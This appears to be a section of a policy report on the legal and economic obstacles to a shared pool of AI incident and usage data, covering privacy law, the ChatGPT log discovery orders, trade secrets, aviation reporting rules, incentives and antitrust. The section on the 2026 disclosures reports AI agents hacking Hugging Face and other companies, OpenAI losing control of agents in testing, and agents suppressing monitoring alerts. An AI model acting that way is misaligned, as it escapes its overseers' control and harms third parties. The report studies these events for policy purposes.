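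By February 2026, the member states had rejected the Commission's revised definition of personal data, according to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026). A later compromise dropped two more of the Commission's four main GDPR reforms, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). Truth on the Market had previously argued that regulators would interpret any new exemptions narrowly. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the head of the EDPS, had the opposite concern and warned that the new definition "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", as quoted in White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

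On 21 October 2026 the Council agreed its negotiating position, which keeps the existing definition and adds rules on pseudonymisation. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it and that Parliament was due to settle its own position in February. Parliament now seems likely to miss that date. On 7 December Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish business federation, reported in *Digital Omnibus* that Parliament's talks had paused because of divisions within its largest political group, the EPP.

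The Council also wants the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, to advise on when pseudonymisation works. The board has separately consulted on a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Until the institutions agree, anyone designing a pool should assume that the present definition will stay and that a steward handling excerpts must comply with the GDPR.

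### American law

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, but several narrower laws apply. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 forbids companies that offer communication or remote computing services to the public from knowingly disclosing the contents of the messages they hold. It defines contents as any information about a message's substance or meaning, and has no exception for messages without names. Users who win a lawsuit can recover at least $1,000 each, although some courts require them to prove actual harm.

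The US Stored Communications Act lets a company disclose a message with the consent of its sender or intended recipient, or of the subscriber if the company is a remote computing service. Congress wrote the Act with email and rented computer storage in mind, and chatbots don't fit neatly into either category. If a chatbot's developer is the intended recipient of a prompt, it could consent to disclosure itself, and the Act would hardly restrict it. If the developer is a computing service that processes a customer's data, the Act protects the contents only when the developer has no authority to access them for purposes other than that processing. Terms that let a developer train models on conversations might therefore remove the protection. A cautious developer would ask users for permission before sharing their conversations.

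The Act is less strict about records that contain no message text, such as the times of a customer's sessions. A company may give these to a private body, but generally not to a government agency without consent or legal process, so a private steward could receive records that a government one could not. The Act probably would not stop a bank from sharing logs of a chatbot it provides only to its staff, because the bank does not offer the chatbot to the public.

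About 20 US states have general privacy laws. California's defines selling personal information as exchanging it for money or "other valuable consideration". A developer that contributed user conversations in return for industry benchmarks might therefore be selling them, and users would then have the right to opt out. State laws generally exempt de-identified data if the company publicly promises not to re-identify it and binds recipients to the same promise. Most of these laws exclude people acting as employees, but California's does not, so an office manager using a chatbot to order chairs would have more rights there than in Texas.

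HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, binds health-care providers, insurers and their contractors, so it covers a hospital's chatbot but not a person describing symptoms to ChatGPT at home. A developer working for the hospital may de-identify patient records for a pool only if its contract allows this. One permitted method is to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including every date more precise than the year. Without those dates, analysts could not tell whether failures began after a particular update. The other method is to have an expert certify that the risk of identification is very small, which could allow more precise dates. Washington State's My Health My Data Act covers much of the consumer use that HIPAA leaves out. It requires a company to get separate consent before sharing health data, unless sharing it is necessary to provide what the user asked for, and it lets users sue.

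The FTC can also treat a company's false privacy promise as a deceptive practice, even if no other privacy law applies. In 2023 the online therapy company BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million after the FTC accused it of promising to keep health information private and then sharing it with advertisers. BetterHelp had hashed its users' email addresses before uploading them, but Facebook could match the hashes to its own accounts. AI companies that exchanged hashed prompts would rely on the same kind of matching, so they should not describe the hashes as anonymous.

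A developer also cannot safely solve the problem by rewriting its privacy policy after it has collected the data. The FTC has warned AI companies that quietly changing their terms to allow new uses of data they already hold may be unfair or deceptive. A pool would do better to start with conversations that users have after receiving a clear notice.

### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

A court can override a company's privacy promises. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how often it reproduces their articles. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve logs that it would otherwise have deleted. These included deleted and temporary chats, according to the news report *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*. OpenAI objected that the order broke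 with long-standing privacy norms. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June, noting that OpenAI's user agreement allowed it to keep data for legal proceedings.

OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats in this way ended on 26 September 2025, but it still had to keep those it had already set aside. The parties then disputed how much OpenAI should hand over. On 7 November Wang ordered OpenAI to produce a random sample of 20 million conversations. They dated from December 2022 to November 2024 and came from consumer accounts, not from business or API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025).

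OpenAI had proposed searching the sample and producing only conversations that involved the publishers' work. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Wang rejected this. A conversation that copied nothing could still be relevant to OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was fair. The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* adds that the logs were relevant to OpenAI's claim that the Times had manipulated evidence.

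OpenAI removed identifying details from the sample, and a protective order restricts what the publishers may do with it. Wang relied on both safeguards and, according to Law360, found that OpenAI had not shown why they were inadequate, given what she called its "exhaustive de-identification" of the logs. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that she refused in early December to reconsider her order. OpenAI (2025) had meanwhile filed an objection with Stein, who upheld the order on 5 January 2026. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes his finding that Wang's rulings were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law".

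The rulings do not help a company that wants to contribute to a pool voluntarily. A court order provides legal authority to disclose, and the judge who issues it can punish misuse, but a pool would have neither the authority nor the power to punish unless its members or a legislature created them. OpenAI's work to de-identify the logs also became a reason to release them, and a steward holding de-identified conversations could face the same argument. A pool should therefore not promise users that nobody outside it will ever read their words. Holding as little text as possible would make that promise less necessary.

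### Counts, excerpts and full traces

The amount of text shared also largely determines how much permission a contributor needs. The chair order could reach the steward in any of three forms.

| What the contributor sends | Main legal difficulty | Consent or contract change |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly counts: one wrong order in 52,000 sessions | A very small group can identify someone; a processor may lack permission to analyse its customer's sessions | A sentence in the privacy notice; for business customers, a contract term that allows safety statistics |
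| A redacted excerpt: the request, the order and the reply, without names | Probably still personal data; may be sensitive; counts as message contents in the US | The user's opt-in, a notice that describes the steward, and a ban on re-identification |
| The full agent trace from a business customer | The customer controls the data; staff, suppliers and others appear in it | A signed agreement with the customer and any companies in between, notice to staff, and strict limits on use |

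Weekly failure counts are by far the easiest data to justify sharing. A company that reads conversations to count failures is processing personal data, so it needs a legal basis under the GDPR. But a properly anonymous total falls outside the GDPR once it leaves the company, and a total covering thousands of customers does not disclose any individual message under the Stored Communications Act. Many developers could probably start by sharing counts from their consumer products after a modest change to their privacy notices.

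Conversation excerpts are harder to share, but the moment of failure is a good time to ask for consent. When the office manager cancels the order, the assistant could show the exact excerpt it proposes to share, with names and addresses already removed, and offer equally prominent buttons to agree or refuse. Under the GDPR, consent must be specific and freely given, so the manager must be able to refuse and keep using the assistant. People may also withdraw consent later, so the software company would have to keep a code that let it find the excerpt and ask the steward to delete it. Because of that code, the excerpt would remain personal data at the software company.

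The office manager's consent would not be enough if the excerpt belonged to the employer. EU regulators are also sceptical of consent that employees give their employers, because an employee may find it hard to refuse. For a business product, the customer should decide whether to take part and rely on a legal basis other than consent for its staff's data, usually legitimate interests. Sensitive details would have to be removed before an excerpt was shared. The steward should also reject excerpts that quote other people at length, because nobody will have asked for those people's consent.

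Sharing a full trace requires the most permission. A developer that receives a trace while serving a customer needs that customer's authorisation to contribute it, even if the developer's own privacy policy mentions safety research. A hospital would also have to comply with HIPAA, and a customer with European staff would need to assess the privacy risks and arrange any transfer abroad.

The software company can sometimes avoid these privacy problems by repeating the order with a fictional office. If the assistant again buys ten times too much, the company can share the new trace, which contains no real person's data. This works only for failures that someone can reproduce, but those are also the easiest for other companies to test for. For other failures, the company that holds the trace should read it and send the steward a coded report.

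### Asking users to donate

Users can also donate their conversations directly. The GDPR entitles people to a copy of their personal data and, in many cases, to receive the data they provided in a machine-readable format. California's law grants similar rights. A steward could invite people to download their chatbot histories, delete anything they would rather keep private and donate the rest. Developers would only need to provide the download, and someone who uses three chatbots could donate all three histories together, which no single developer could supply.

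Donation would still leave some legal problems. The steward would become a controller with its own duties and would need explicit consent for sensitive details. Donors could not consent for the people they discussed, and most could not donate records from an employer's account. A download may also omit the standing instructions and tool results needed to explain an agent's mistake.

Selection bias is a worse problem for measuring risk. If a share p of all sessions contains a failure, and users donate a share a of the failed sessions and b of the others, the failure rate in the donated data is

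p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Suppose 1% of sessions fail and users donate 1% of the successful ones. If annoyed users donate 5% of the failed sessions, the donated data will show a failure rate of 4.8%. If the failures are embarrassing and users donate only 0.2% of them, the data will show a failure rate of 0.2%. Selective sharing of this kind probably contributed to the gap in sexual content between WildChat and ShareGPT.

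Recruiting more donors would not fix this, because the bias comes from who donates and what they leave out. The steward could correct the rate if it knew a and b, but to estimate them it would need the total number of failed sessions, which only the companies can count. Donated conversations would be more useful for discovering kinds of failure that nobody had thought to count. The steward could then ask every developer to search for those failures, including developers whose users had donated nothing.

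## Trade secrets, lawsuits and the reasons to contribute

Companies would have to run those searches at their own expense and give the results to a body that also serves their rivals. Even where privacy law allows this, each company needs a reason to take part, and its sales staff and lawyers will have reasons to refuse.

### What a rival could learn

The seven-field minimum record contains no conversation text, but a competitor could still learn a lot from it. A pool would also need records of unreleased models to catch failures in testing, and those records would reveal more.

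| Record | What a rival could infer |
|---|---|
| Sessions per week, by product | Demand, and whether a launch or price cut worked |
| Deployment type and sector | Which customers a developer is winning, perhaps by name in a sector with one large buyer |
| Model version behind each reply | Routing, meaning which requests go to which model |
| Filter triggers and failures, by type | Where the safeguards are weak |
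| Tool permissions and test runs | Abilities the developer has not announced |

Many products route easy requests to a small, cheap model and hard ones to a large one. A rival that knew the share sent to each could estimate what an average reply costs and how far it could undercut the price.

Companies already share information about weak safeguards, even though it is dangerous in anyone's hands. They do this through the Frontier Model Forum, which built legal and technical arrangements meant to protect members' intellectual property. Unlike that exchange, a telemetry pool needs session counts to calculate failure rates, and those counts are also a measure of sales.

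American law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Giving the secret to a steward under a confidentiality contract should meet that test. But if the secret leaks to a rival, a company that sues can at best recover money and restrict how the rival uses what it now knows.

### Totals that expose a member

Even when a pool publishes only industry totals, members of a small pool can work out each other's figures. Suppose a two-member pool reports 70 million sessions. The member that had 30 million can subtract its own figure and learn that the other had 40 million. In a pool of three, two members could combine their figures and subtract them from the total to get the third's.

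A larger pool has the same weakness if one member dominates it. In an invented example, company A has 90 million sessions and five others, including company B, have 2 million each, for a total of 100 million. B subtracts its own 2 million and knows that A had at most 98 million, which is only 9% too high. If B assumes that the other four are the same size as itself, it gets A's exact figure. Statistical offices have the same problem when one firm dominates an industry. Many of them use a p-percent rule, under which they withhold a total if one contributor could use it to estimate another's figure to within p percent. With p set at 10, they would withhold the total in this example.

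The techniques that protect users do little to protect companies. Secure aggregation still reveals the total, so when a new member joins, others can estimate its size from the increase. Noise small enough to keep a weekly failure count usable would not disguise a figure of 90 million, and hiding company A would take so much noise that the total would be useless.

The pool's steward could publish the median of the companies' failure rates, tell each company privately how it compares, and keep the session counts confidential. In a pool of two, however, each company could work out the other's rate from the median and its own. Delaying publication also helps, because demand figures that are six months old are less useful to a rival. Warnings about live faults can't wait that long, but they can leave out session counts.

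### What protects the airlines' submissions

Airlines also worried that journalists and the public would read their safety reports. Congress responded in 1996 with section 40123 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, *Protection of voluntarily submitted information*, which forbids the FAA to disclose safety information that companies submit voluntarily. The ban applies only if the FAA finds that disclosure would discourage such submissions, that the submissions help it do its job, and that withholding them is consistent with its safety duties. A 2024 amendment extended the ban to third parties that receive the information from the FAA.

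Section 44735 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, *Limitation on disclosure of safety information*, dates from 2012 and names particular programmes. It exempts from public-records requests voluntary staff reports, flight-recorder data and analyses prepared under the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS). The exemption does not apply to de-identified information. An AI version of the law would have to specify whether a pooled total counts as de-identified if a rival can work out one member's figure from it.

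The FAA's detailed rules are in Part 193 of title 14, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Voluntarily Submitted Information*. They have several exceptions:

- The FAA may publish de-identified summaries to explain why it wants to change a rule.
- It may disclose a submission to correct a hazard that continues uncorrected, to support a criminal investigation or to deal with a threat to civil aviation.
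- If it obtains the same facts from another source, the protection does not cover them.
- If it receives a subpoena, it consults the company that submitted the information. Unless both agree to release it, the FAA withholds it until a court orders otherwise.

Part 193 also does not grant immunity. Other policies set any limits on enforcement, and Part 193 generally does not protect information that a company had to submit by law. The protection is extended one programme at a time. In 2025 the FAA proposed extending it to two newer programmes, according to PolicyRisk's *FAA Wants Some Aviation Safety Information Kept Under Wraps*.

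### The Comair reports

A lawsuit tested how far this protection reaches. In August 2006 a Comair jet crashed at Lexington, Kentucky, after trying to take off from the wrong runway, killing 49 of the 50 people aboard. Lawyers for the victims asked for reports that Comair's staff had filed under the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), one of the voluntary schemes that feed ASIAS. Comair argued that if it had to hand over the reports, the programme would "wither and die".

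The court ordered Comair to produce the ASAP materials in 2008. Holland & Knight's *Court Holds Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) Materials Not Protected by Privilege* (2008) explains that the judge read section 40123 as a ban on release to the general public, which did not include plaintiffs bound by a confidentiality order. He wrote that if this endangered air safety, the airlines should ask the FAA or Congress to change the rules. Congress has since changed the statutes, but both sections still restrict only the government and those who receive information from it, and neither expressly protects an airline's own copy from a plaintiff.

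The Regional Airline Association told the court that disclosure would threaten the programme (AIN, 2008). John Prater, the pilots' union leader, warned that the ruling could destroy it nationwide. The judge, Karl Forester, was unimpressed and compared Comair's argument to "cymbals banging together very loudly" (Claims Journal, *Aviation Officials Say Kentucky Ruling Could Jeopardize Safety Reporting*, 2008).

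ASIAS's large stock of safety reports shows that the programme did not wither, but the number of reports does not indicate whether pilots became more careful about what they wrote.

### California's law and the reach of a subpoena

AI companies have much less protection. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The state's Public Records Act does not apply to the 15-day reports, but the office or the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after considering the risks to trade secrets and security.

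From January 2027, the office must also produce an annual summary without names, but the law covers so few developers that readers may be able to guess who reported what.

California's SB 53 would not help a pool much. The critical incidents it covers mostly involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Session counts and most near misses do not qualify, and the law's exemption from public records requests covers reports to the state, not contributions to a private steward. SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equally strict federal reporting rule. If reports then went to a federal agency, their confidentiality would depend on federal law. The EU's AI Act requires authorities to protect the trade secrets that developers send them, but they may use the same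 information to enforce the Act.

| Record | Public-records request | Subpoena or court order |
|---|---|---|
| Airline submission held by the FAA | FAA refuses | FAA must comply if a court orders it |
| Airline's own copy | Does not apply | Plaintiffs can obtain it, as in the Comair case |
| AI incident report held by California | Exempt | The exemption does not mention subpoenas |
| AI developer's own logs | Does not apply | Plaintiffs can obtain them, as in the ChatGPT log dispute |
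| Data and analyses held by a private AI steward | Does not apply | No special protection |

A pool would also create evidence. Suppose its steward writes to a developer in March that the developer's agents contact outside addresses four times as often as the norm, and in June one of those agents breaks into a hospital's network. The hospital's lawyers could use the letter to help show that the developer knew of the danger, a letter it would not have received if it had stayed out of the pool.

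### What happened after the disclosures of 2026

This fear is realistic, though the lawsuits of autumn 2026 only partly support it. On 14 October eight states filed separate suits against OpenAI under their consumer-protection laws. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) lists them as Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana. Most of the claims concern ChatGPT's effects on children and vulnerable adults. Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the states also accuse OpenAI of creating agents that hacked other companies and of misleading people about its safety testing. The states would probably have sued even without the disclosures about agents, since Florida had brought a similar case in June, before the Hugging Face breach.

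California's suit of 16 November is a better test because it is about the agents. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and misled the public about its testing. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI had told Bonta's office of more than 80 occasions in testing when it lost control of its agents. That figure is now in the complaint. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), Bonta also cites OpenAI's own report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. OpenAI responds that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major lab has identified.

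The state wants OpenAI to pay fines of $2,500 per violation, give up its profits from the practices, and change them. The fines would total $200,000, a small sum for OpenAI, if a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, but $2.5 billion if it counted a million misled users. A lawyer advising a company on whether to contribute records would have to consider both possibilities.

A non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in September under California's computer-crime law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) notes that the suit relies on a state law that bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. Where that law applies, a trace that proves what an agent did could also prove much of the case against its developer. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

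OpenAI could not have kept the Hugging Face breach quiet, because the victim had already announced it. Anthropic voluntarily disclosed intrusions that the victims it reached had not noticed, and both companies now face a possible investigation. The European Commission questioned them after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

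Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could begin in December or January, with fines of up to 3% of annual sales. The Commission says it has only requested information and is still assessing the replies. The AI Act exempts research, and legal experts doubt that it covers incidents during testing.

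None of these authorities objects to disclosure itself. The deception claims penalise companies for reassuring the public while holding evidence of danger. But a company that searches its logs and finds a problem must either disclose it, and perhaps supply evidence against itself, or keep quiet and risk a claim of deception. A company that never searches avoids both risks until somebody else discovers the damage, so companies have an incentive not to do the searching that a pool depends on.

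### Candour or shelter for negligence

The Frontier Model Forum argues that information sharing quickly loses value if participants fear penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage. It also warns that companies will limit what they share if participating triggers a legal duty to report. In CircleID, a pilot who strayed into restricted airspace describes how aviation removed a similar fear. He sent his report to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, and he gained limited immunity because he filed promptly and the violation was inadvertent.

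*The Erosion of Secrecy in Air Disaster Litigation* (2023) argues, from the perspective of lawyers for crash victims, that important facts about crashes often first emerge in pretrial discovery, when each side must give the other its relevant records, even though the NTSB investigates in public. Justin Philip Flores, a reader of the CircleID article, doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies immunity after the summer's containment failures. He pointed out that without an equivalent of radar, the public learned of the AI cases only when companies chose to disclose them, and the pilot conceded the point.

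Both sides can cite aviation, which protects people who report mistakes but still holds airlines liable for crashes. Comair's staff could report honest errors without fear of losing their jobs, and the victims' families could still sue the airline. The FAA often waives fines for violations that an airline discloses and fixes. In 2012 Congress required inspectors to verify that the airline had fixed the underlying cause and had not previously disclosed a violation with the same cause.

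A 2005 federal law gives American hospitals protection closer to what an AI pool would need. Reports that a hospital prepares for a recognised patient-safety organisation are privileged, so plaintiffs generally cannot obtain them, though they can still obtain the patient's medical record. An AI law could likewise protect companies' coded reports to the steward and the steward's letters in reply, but not the original logs. The hospital injured by the rogue agent could then obtain the agent's trace but not the March letter.

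That would make its case harder to prove, which is a drawback. Companies would also be tempted to send embarrassing internal analyses through the pool to make them privileged. Hospitals and patients have fought in court over similar tactics. The law should therefore exclude from the privilege any document a company would have written anyway.

### Six companies and one pool

Even with no legal risk, each company might prefer to let the others contribute. Suppose six companies could join a pool, each company loses 3 a month by contributing, and each contribution is worth 1 a month to every company with access, including the contributor. These numbers are invented and have no particular unit. If all six contribute, each receives 6 and loses 3, for a net gain of 3.

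| Companies contributing | Each contributor nets | Each company that withholds nets, with open access | Each company that withholds nets, with members-only access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | – | – |

With open access, a company that withholds its data while the other five contribute nets 5 instead of 3. This free-riding leaves it 2 better off whatever the others do, because it would lose 3 by contributing and gain only 1 from its own contribution. If all six withhold for this reason, they all get nothing, although together they could have gained 18.

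Restricting access to members prevents free riding but makes a pool hard to start. The first company to join loses 2, the second loses 1 and the third breaks even, so a company gains by joining only if the pool already has at least three members. A new pool starts empty and is therefore likely to stay empty, although a full pool would also be stable.

The simplest way to keep any company from risking being the only member is a contract that takes effect only once four companies have signed it. Airlines may have had a similar reason to begin ASIAS, the aviation safety data-sharing program, as a group.

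Legal risk can make any such arrangement fail. If joining adds an expected legal cost of 4 a month, each member of a full pool loses 1 a month overall, and companies will not stay under any rule about access.

The example also assumes that all six companies gain equally, which is unrealistic. If company A has 90 million of the 100 million sessions and the other five have 2 million each, the pool increases A's data by only 11%, while each small company gets access to 50 times what it had. A would gain the least from joining and expose the most data, but a pool without it would cover only a tenth of all sessions.

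### Ways to make joining worthwhile

| Remedy | Effect in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal (members-only) access | A company that withholds gets 0 instead of up to 5 | Does not start the pool; members may send poor data |
| Insurer or customer requirement | A discount or contract worth more than 2 makes contributing pay, whatever others do | Insurers and customers must value membership |
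| Public funding | A payment of more than 2 to each contributor has the same effect | Taxpayers fund profitable companies |
| Narrow immunity | Removes some of the extra legal cost | Does not reduce the basic cost of 3 |
| Legal compulsion | Nobody can withhold | Companies may supply the minimum |

Reciprocal access, which lets companies see the pooled data only if they contribute their own, is the obvious incentive to start with. The steward would have to check what members send, because a company could otherwise gain full access with a few records that are easy to share, such as counts from a product that rarely fails. A minimum standard should require each member to report on its main products.

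Restricting access also conflicts with the public interest. The CircleID article argues for keeping reports confidential but making the lessons public, because nonmembers also build and use AI. Publishing the lessons gives free-riders part of the benefit. In the example, a full pool could publish findings worth just under 60% of its value before a member would do better to leave. If it published 40%, members would stay, but joining would be worthwhile only with at least five members instead of four. So the steward could probably publish warnings and fixes without losing members, while reserving the detailed benchmarks for them.

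Insurers and large customers may have the best chance of persuading company A to join. A bank choosing between two AI suppliers could make membership a condition of its contract, and an insurer could charge members less. Insurers would initially have no evidence that members suffer fewer losses, so customers may have to act before them. Government departments, as customers, could set the same condition without new legislation.

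Subsidizing the pool would cost a government much less if only members had access. With open access, it would have to pay each of the six companies slightly more than 2 a month, or over 12 in total, for as long as the pool lasted. With members-only access, it could cover just the founders' losses. If one company joined each month, that would cost 2 in the first month, 2 in the second and nothing from the third.

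Mandatory reporting would cover every company, including A, but the data might be worse. A company that must report failures has a reason to define them narrowly and to stop looking once it has complied. Under rules like Part 193, mandatory reports would also generally not get the protection given to voluntary ones. Mandatory reporting seems better suited to session counts, which an auditor can check against billing records, than to near misses, which a company can easily fail to notice.

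### Who stays out

A voluntary pool will also give a biased picture of the industry, because companies with good records have less to fear from sharing them. Suppose six companies have equal numbers of sessions. The four that join average one failure per 10,000 sessions, and the two that stay out average four. The pool's average will be one, half the true industry average of two.

A member with 1.5 failures per 10,000 would then look worse than the norm, even though it is better than the industry average. If its managers were embarrassed, they might withdraw it from the pool. The norm would fall again, and the next-worst member would look bad. ASIAS largely avoids this problem because it covers nearly the whole industry.

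The pool could also be biased in the opposite direction if companies joined to repair their reputations after a public failure. The steward could not tell from members' data alone which way the pool was biased. It should publish the share of known AI use that the pool covers and call its figure a members' norm until that share is high.

Members can also be selective, for example by enrolling a chatbot but not a coding agent that can delete files. A member facing a lawsuit may withdraw on its lawyers' advice just when its records would be most useful. The membership contract should require several months' notice and let the steward keep the counts it already has, so that a sudden departure does not make the industry look safer.

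## Competition law and data sharing among rivals

A contract that requires rivals to report their session counts to a shared body, and prevents them from leaving at short notice, could also break competition law. AI companies and their supporters often cite this law (called antitrust law in the US) as a reason for cooperating so little on safety. The law probably would not stop a carefully designed pool from sharing old failure rates, but it is a more serious obstacle to sharing detailed usage figures and to joint action against anyone who copies the companies' models.

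### How session counts could keep prices high

Suppose six developers charge businesses the same high price and each earns 10 a month, in invented units. One of them could secretly offer discounts and earn 25 a month until the others noticed. They would then cut their own prices, and everyone would earn 4. If the others took m months to notice, the discounter would earn

25m + 4 × (12 − m)

over a year, against 120 for leaving its price alone. Secret discounts therefore pay only if they stay secret for more than about three and a half months.

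Large customers often negotiate prices privately, so rivals might well take that long to notice a discount. But if a pool circulated each company's weekly session counts, rivals would see the discounter's sudden growth within weeks. Discounting would no longer be profitable, and customers would go on paying the high price even though no two companies had discussed it. Counts that were six months old would do much less harm, because a discounter would still earn 174 over the year if rivals had no other source of information.

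### What American courts look for

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, as illegal per se, so a plaintiff only has to prove the agreement existed. They judge most others by their effects, under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show substantial harm to competition. The defendants can then point to a benefit, such as a better product, and the plaintiff can reply that the defendants could have achieved it in a less harmful way.

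Courts normally judge information exchanges between competitors under the rule of reason, though an exchange can also serve as evidence of a price-fixing agreement. In *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969), companies that made about 90% of the cardboard boxes supplied in the southeastern United States had told each other, on request, the latest prices they had charged or quoted to particular customers. The Supreme Court found the exchange illegal. In *Maple Flooring* (1925), it had allowed a trade association to circulate average costs and details of past sales without naming the buyers.

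Under these cases and later ones, some exchanges are much safer than others. Sharing prices, costs or sales is riskier than sharing technical faults. Recent figures are riskier than old ones, and figures for one company or customer are riskier than an average of many. Courts also consider who sees the results, because data that customers can use to compare suppliers may increase competition. A pool that only lets members see its data, to prevent free-riding, therefore looks more suspicious.

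The last factor is market concentration, which matters because a few large companies can coordinate more easily than many small ones. US agencies measure it by squaring each company's percentage share of the market and adding the results. They consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. Six developers of equal size would score about 1,670. If one had 90% of the market and the other five had 2% each, the score would be 8,120.

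Using a steward does not eliminate antitrust risk. In 2023 the Justice Department sued Agri Stats, a company that collected data from meat processors and sold them reports without company names. The department alleged that processors could often work out whose figures they were reading and used the reports to raise prices. It also objected that Agri Stats would not sell its sales reports to meat buyers. Private parties can also sue, and those who win can recover three times their losses.

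### The European test

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition "by object" or by effect. A restriction by object resembles a per se offence, because the authorities need not prove its effect. European law puts more information exchanges in this category than American law does. The European Commission's 2023 Horizontal Guidelines on cooperation between competitors place exchanges about planned prices, production capacity and the features of future products in this category. Test records from unreleased models could reveal such features.

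Under the guidelines, each participant in a data pool should see only its own data and an aggregate of everyone else's, and an independent manager can hold the rest under strict confidentiality rules. ASIAS works in much the same way. In *Asnef-Equifax* (2006), the EU's Court of Justice considered a register through which Spanish lenders shared borrowers' credit records. It held that such a register does not in principle restrict competition if the market is not highly concentrated, lenders cannot identify each other and all of them can join on equal terms. An AI pool could be designed to meet the last two conditions, but the market among leading developers might be too concentrated to meet the first.

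An exchange that restricts competition can still be lawful under Article 101(3). The companies must prove that it brings real improvements, that consumers get a fair share of them, that the restriction is indispensable and that substantial competition remains. If they fail, the Commission can fine each company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. An American exemption would not bind the Commission, so a pool with members active in both the US and the EU would have to satisfy both systems.

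### The guidance that the agencies withdrew

American companies used to have a published standard for data exchanges among rivals. In the 1990s the Justice Department and the FTC described a "safety zone" for health-care providers that exchanged price and cost data, and companies in other industries also relied on it. A third party had to manage the exchange, and the data had to be more than three months old. Each statistic needed at least five contributors, none accounting for more than 25% of it, and recipients could not be given statistics that let them identify anyone's figures. Six developers of equal size could have met these terms, but a pool in which one company had 90% of all sessions would have exceeded the 25% limit.

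The Justice Department withdrew the safety zone in February 2023 and the FTC followed in July. One objection to it was that modern software can extract far more from old or aggregated data than the agencies had expected when they wrote it. In December 2024 the agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000. The safety zone in those guidelines was limited to collaborations with no more than 20% of the market, so it would not have covered a pool of the leading AI developers, but the guidelines did explain how the agencies would analyse one. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, was then a commissioner and voted against withdrawing them.

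In February 2026 the agencies opened an inquiry into replacing the guidelines. Several organisations, including the research institute RAND, asked them to cover AI security, according to Just Security. The agencies were still working on the update on 1 July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of antitrust experts in *The Prompt* (2026) what the update should address. The agencies do not appear to have issued new guidelines by early December.

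A company can still ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a proposed arrangement, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. A drawback, according to Just Security, is that both often take months. That delay is a serious problem for engineers who have just discovered an attack, but a much smaller one for a pool, whose members would probably spend months negotiating its rules anyway.

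Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, companies that notify the government of a qualifying joint venture are judged under the rule of reason and are liable only for actual damages, not triple. Just Security considers the Act mostly unsuitable for AI security work because it depends on formal contracts, which take too long for fast-moving research, but a telemetry pool would need a formal contract anyway. The Act covers collecting and analyzing research information, but it excludes exchanges of sales data that the venture does not reasonably require. Members would therefore need to show why the steward needs their session counts.

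### The cybersecurity precedent

Companies once had similar antitrust concerns about warning each other of cyberattacks. In April 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC issued a joint statement that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. They reasoned that this information is usually technical, such as a malware signature, and reveals little about prices or business plans.

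The statement did not bind private plaintiffs or state authorities, so Congress went further with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Under the Act, private companies do not violate antitrust law when they exchange cyber threat indicators, or help each other prevent or investigate cyber threats, for cybersecurity purposes. They must remove personal information that they know is not directly related to the threat. Just Security suggests that the Act may have changed little about what was legal but made the law much clearer.

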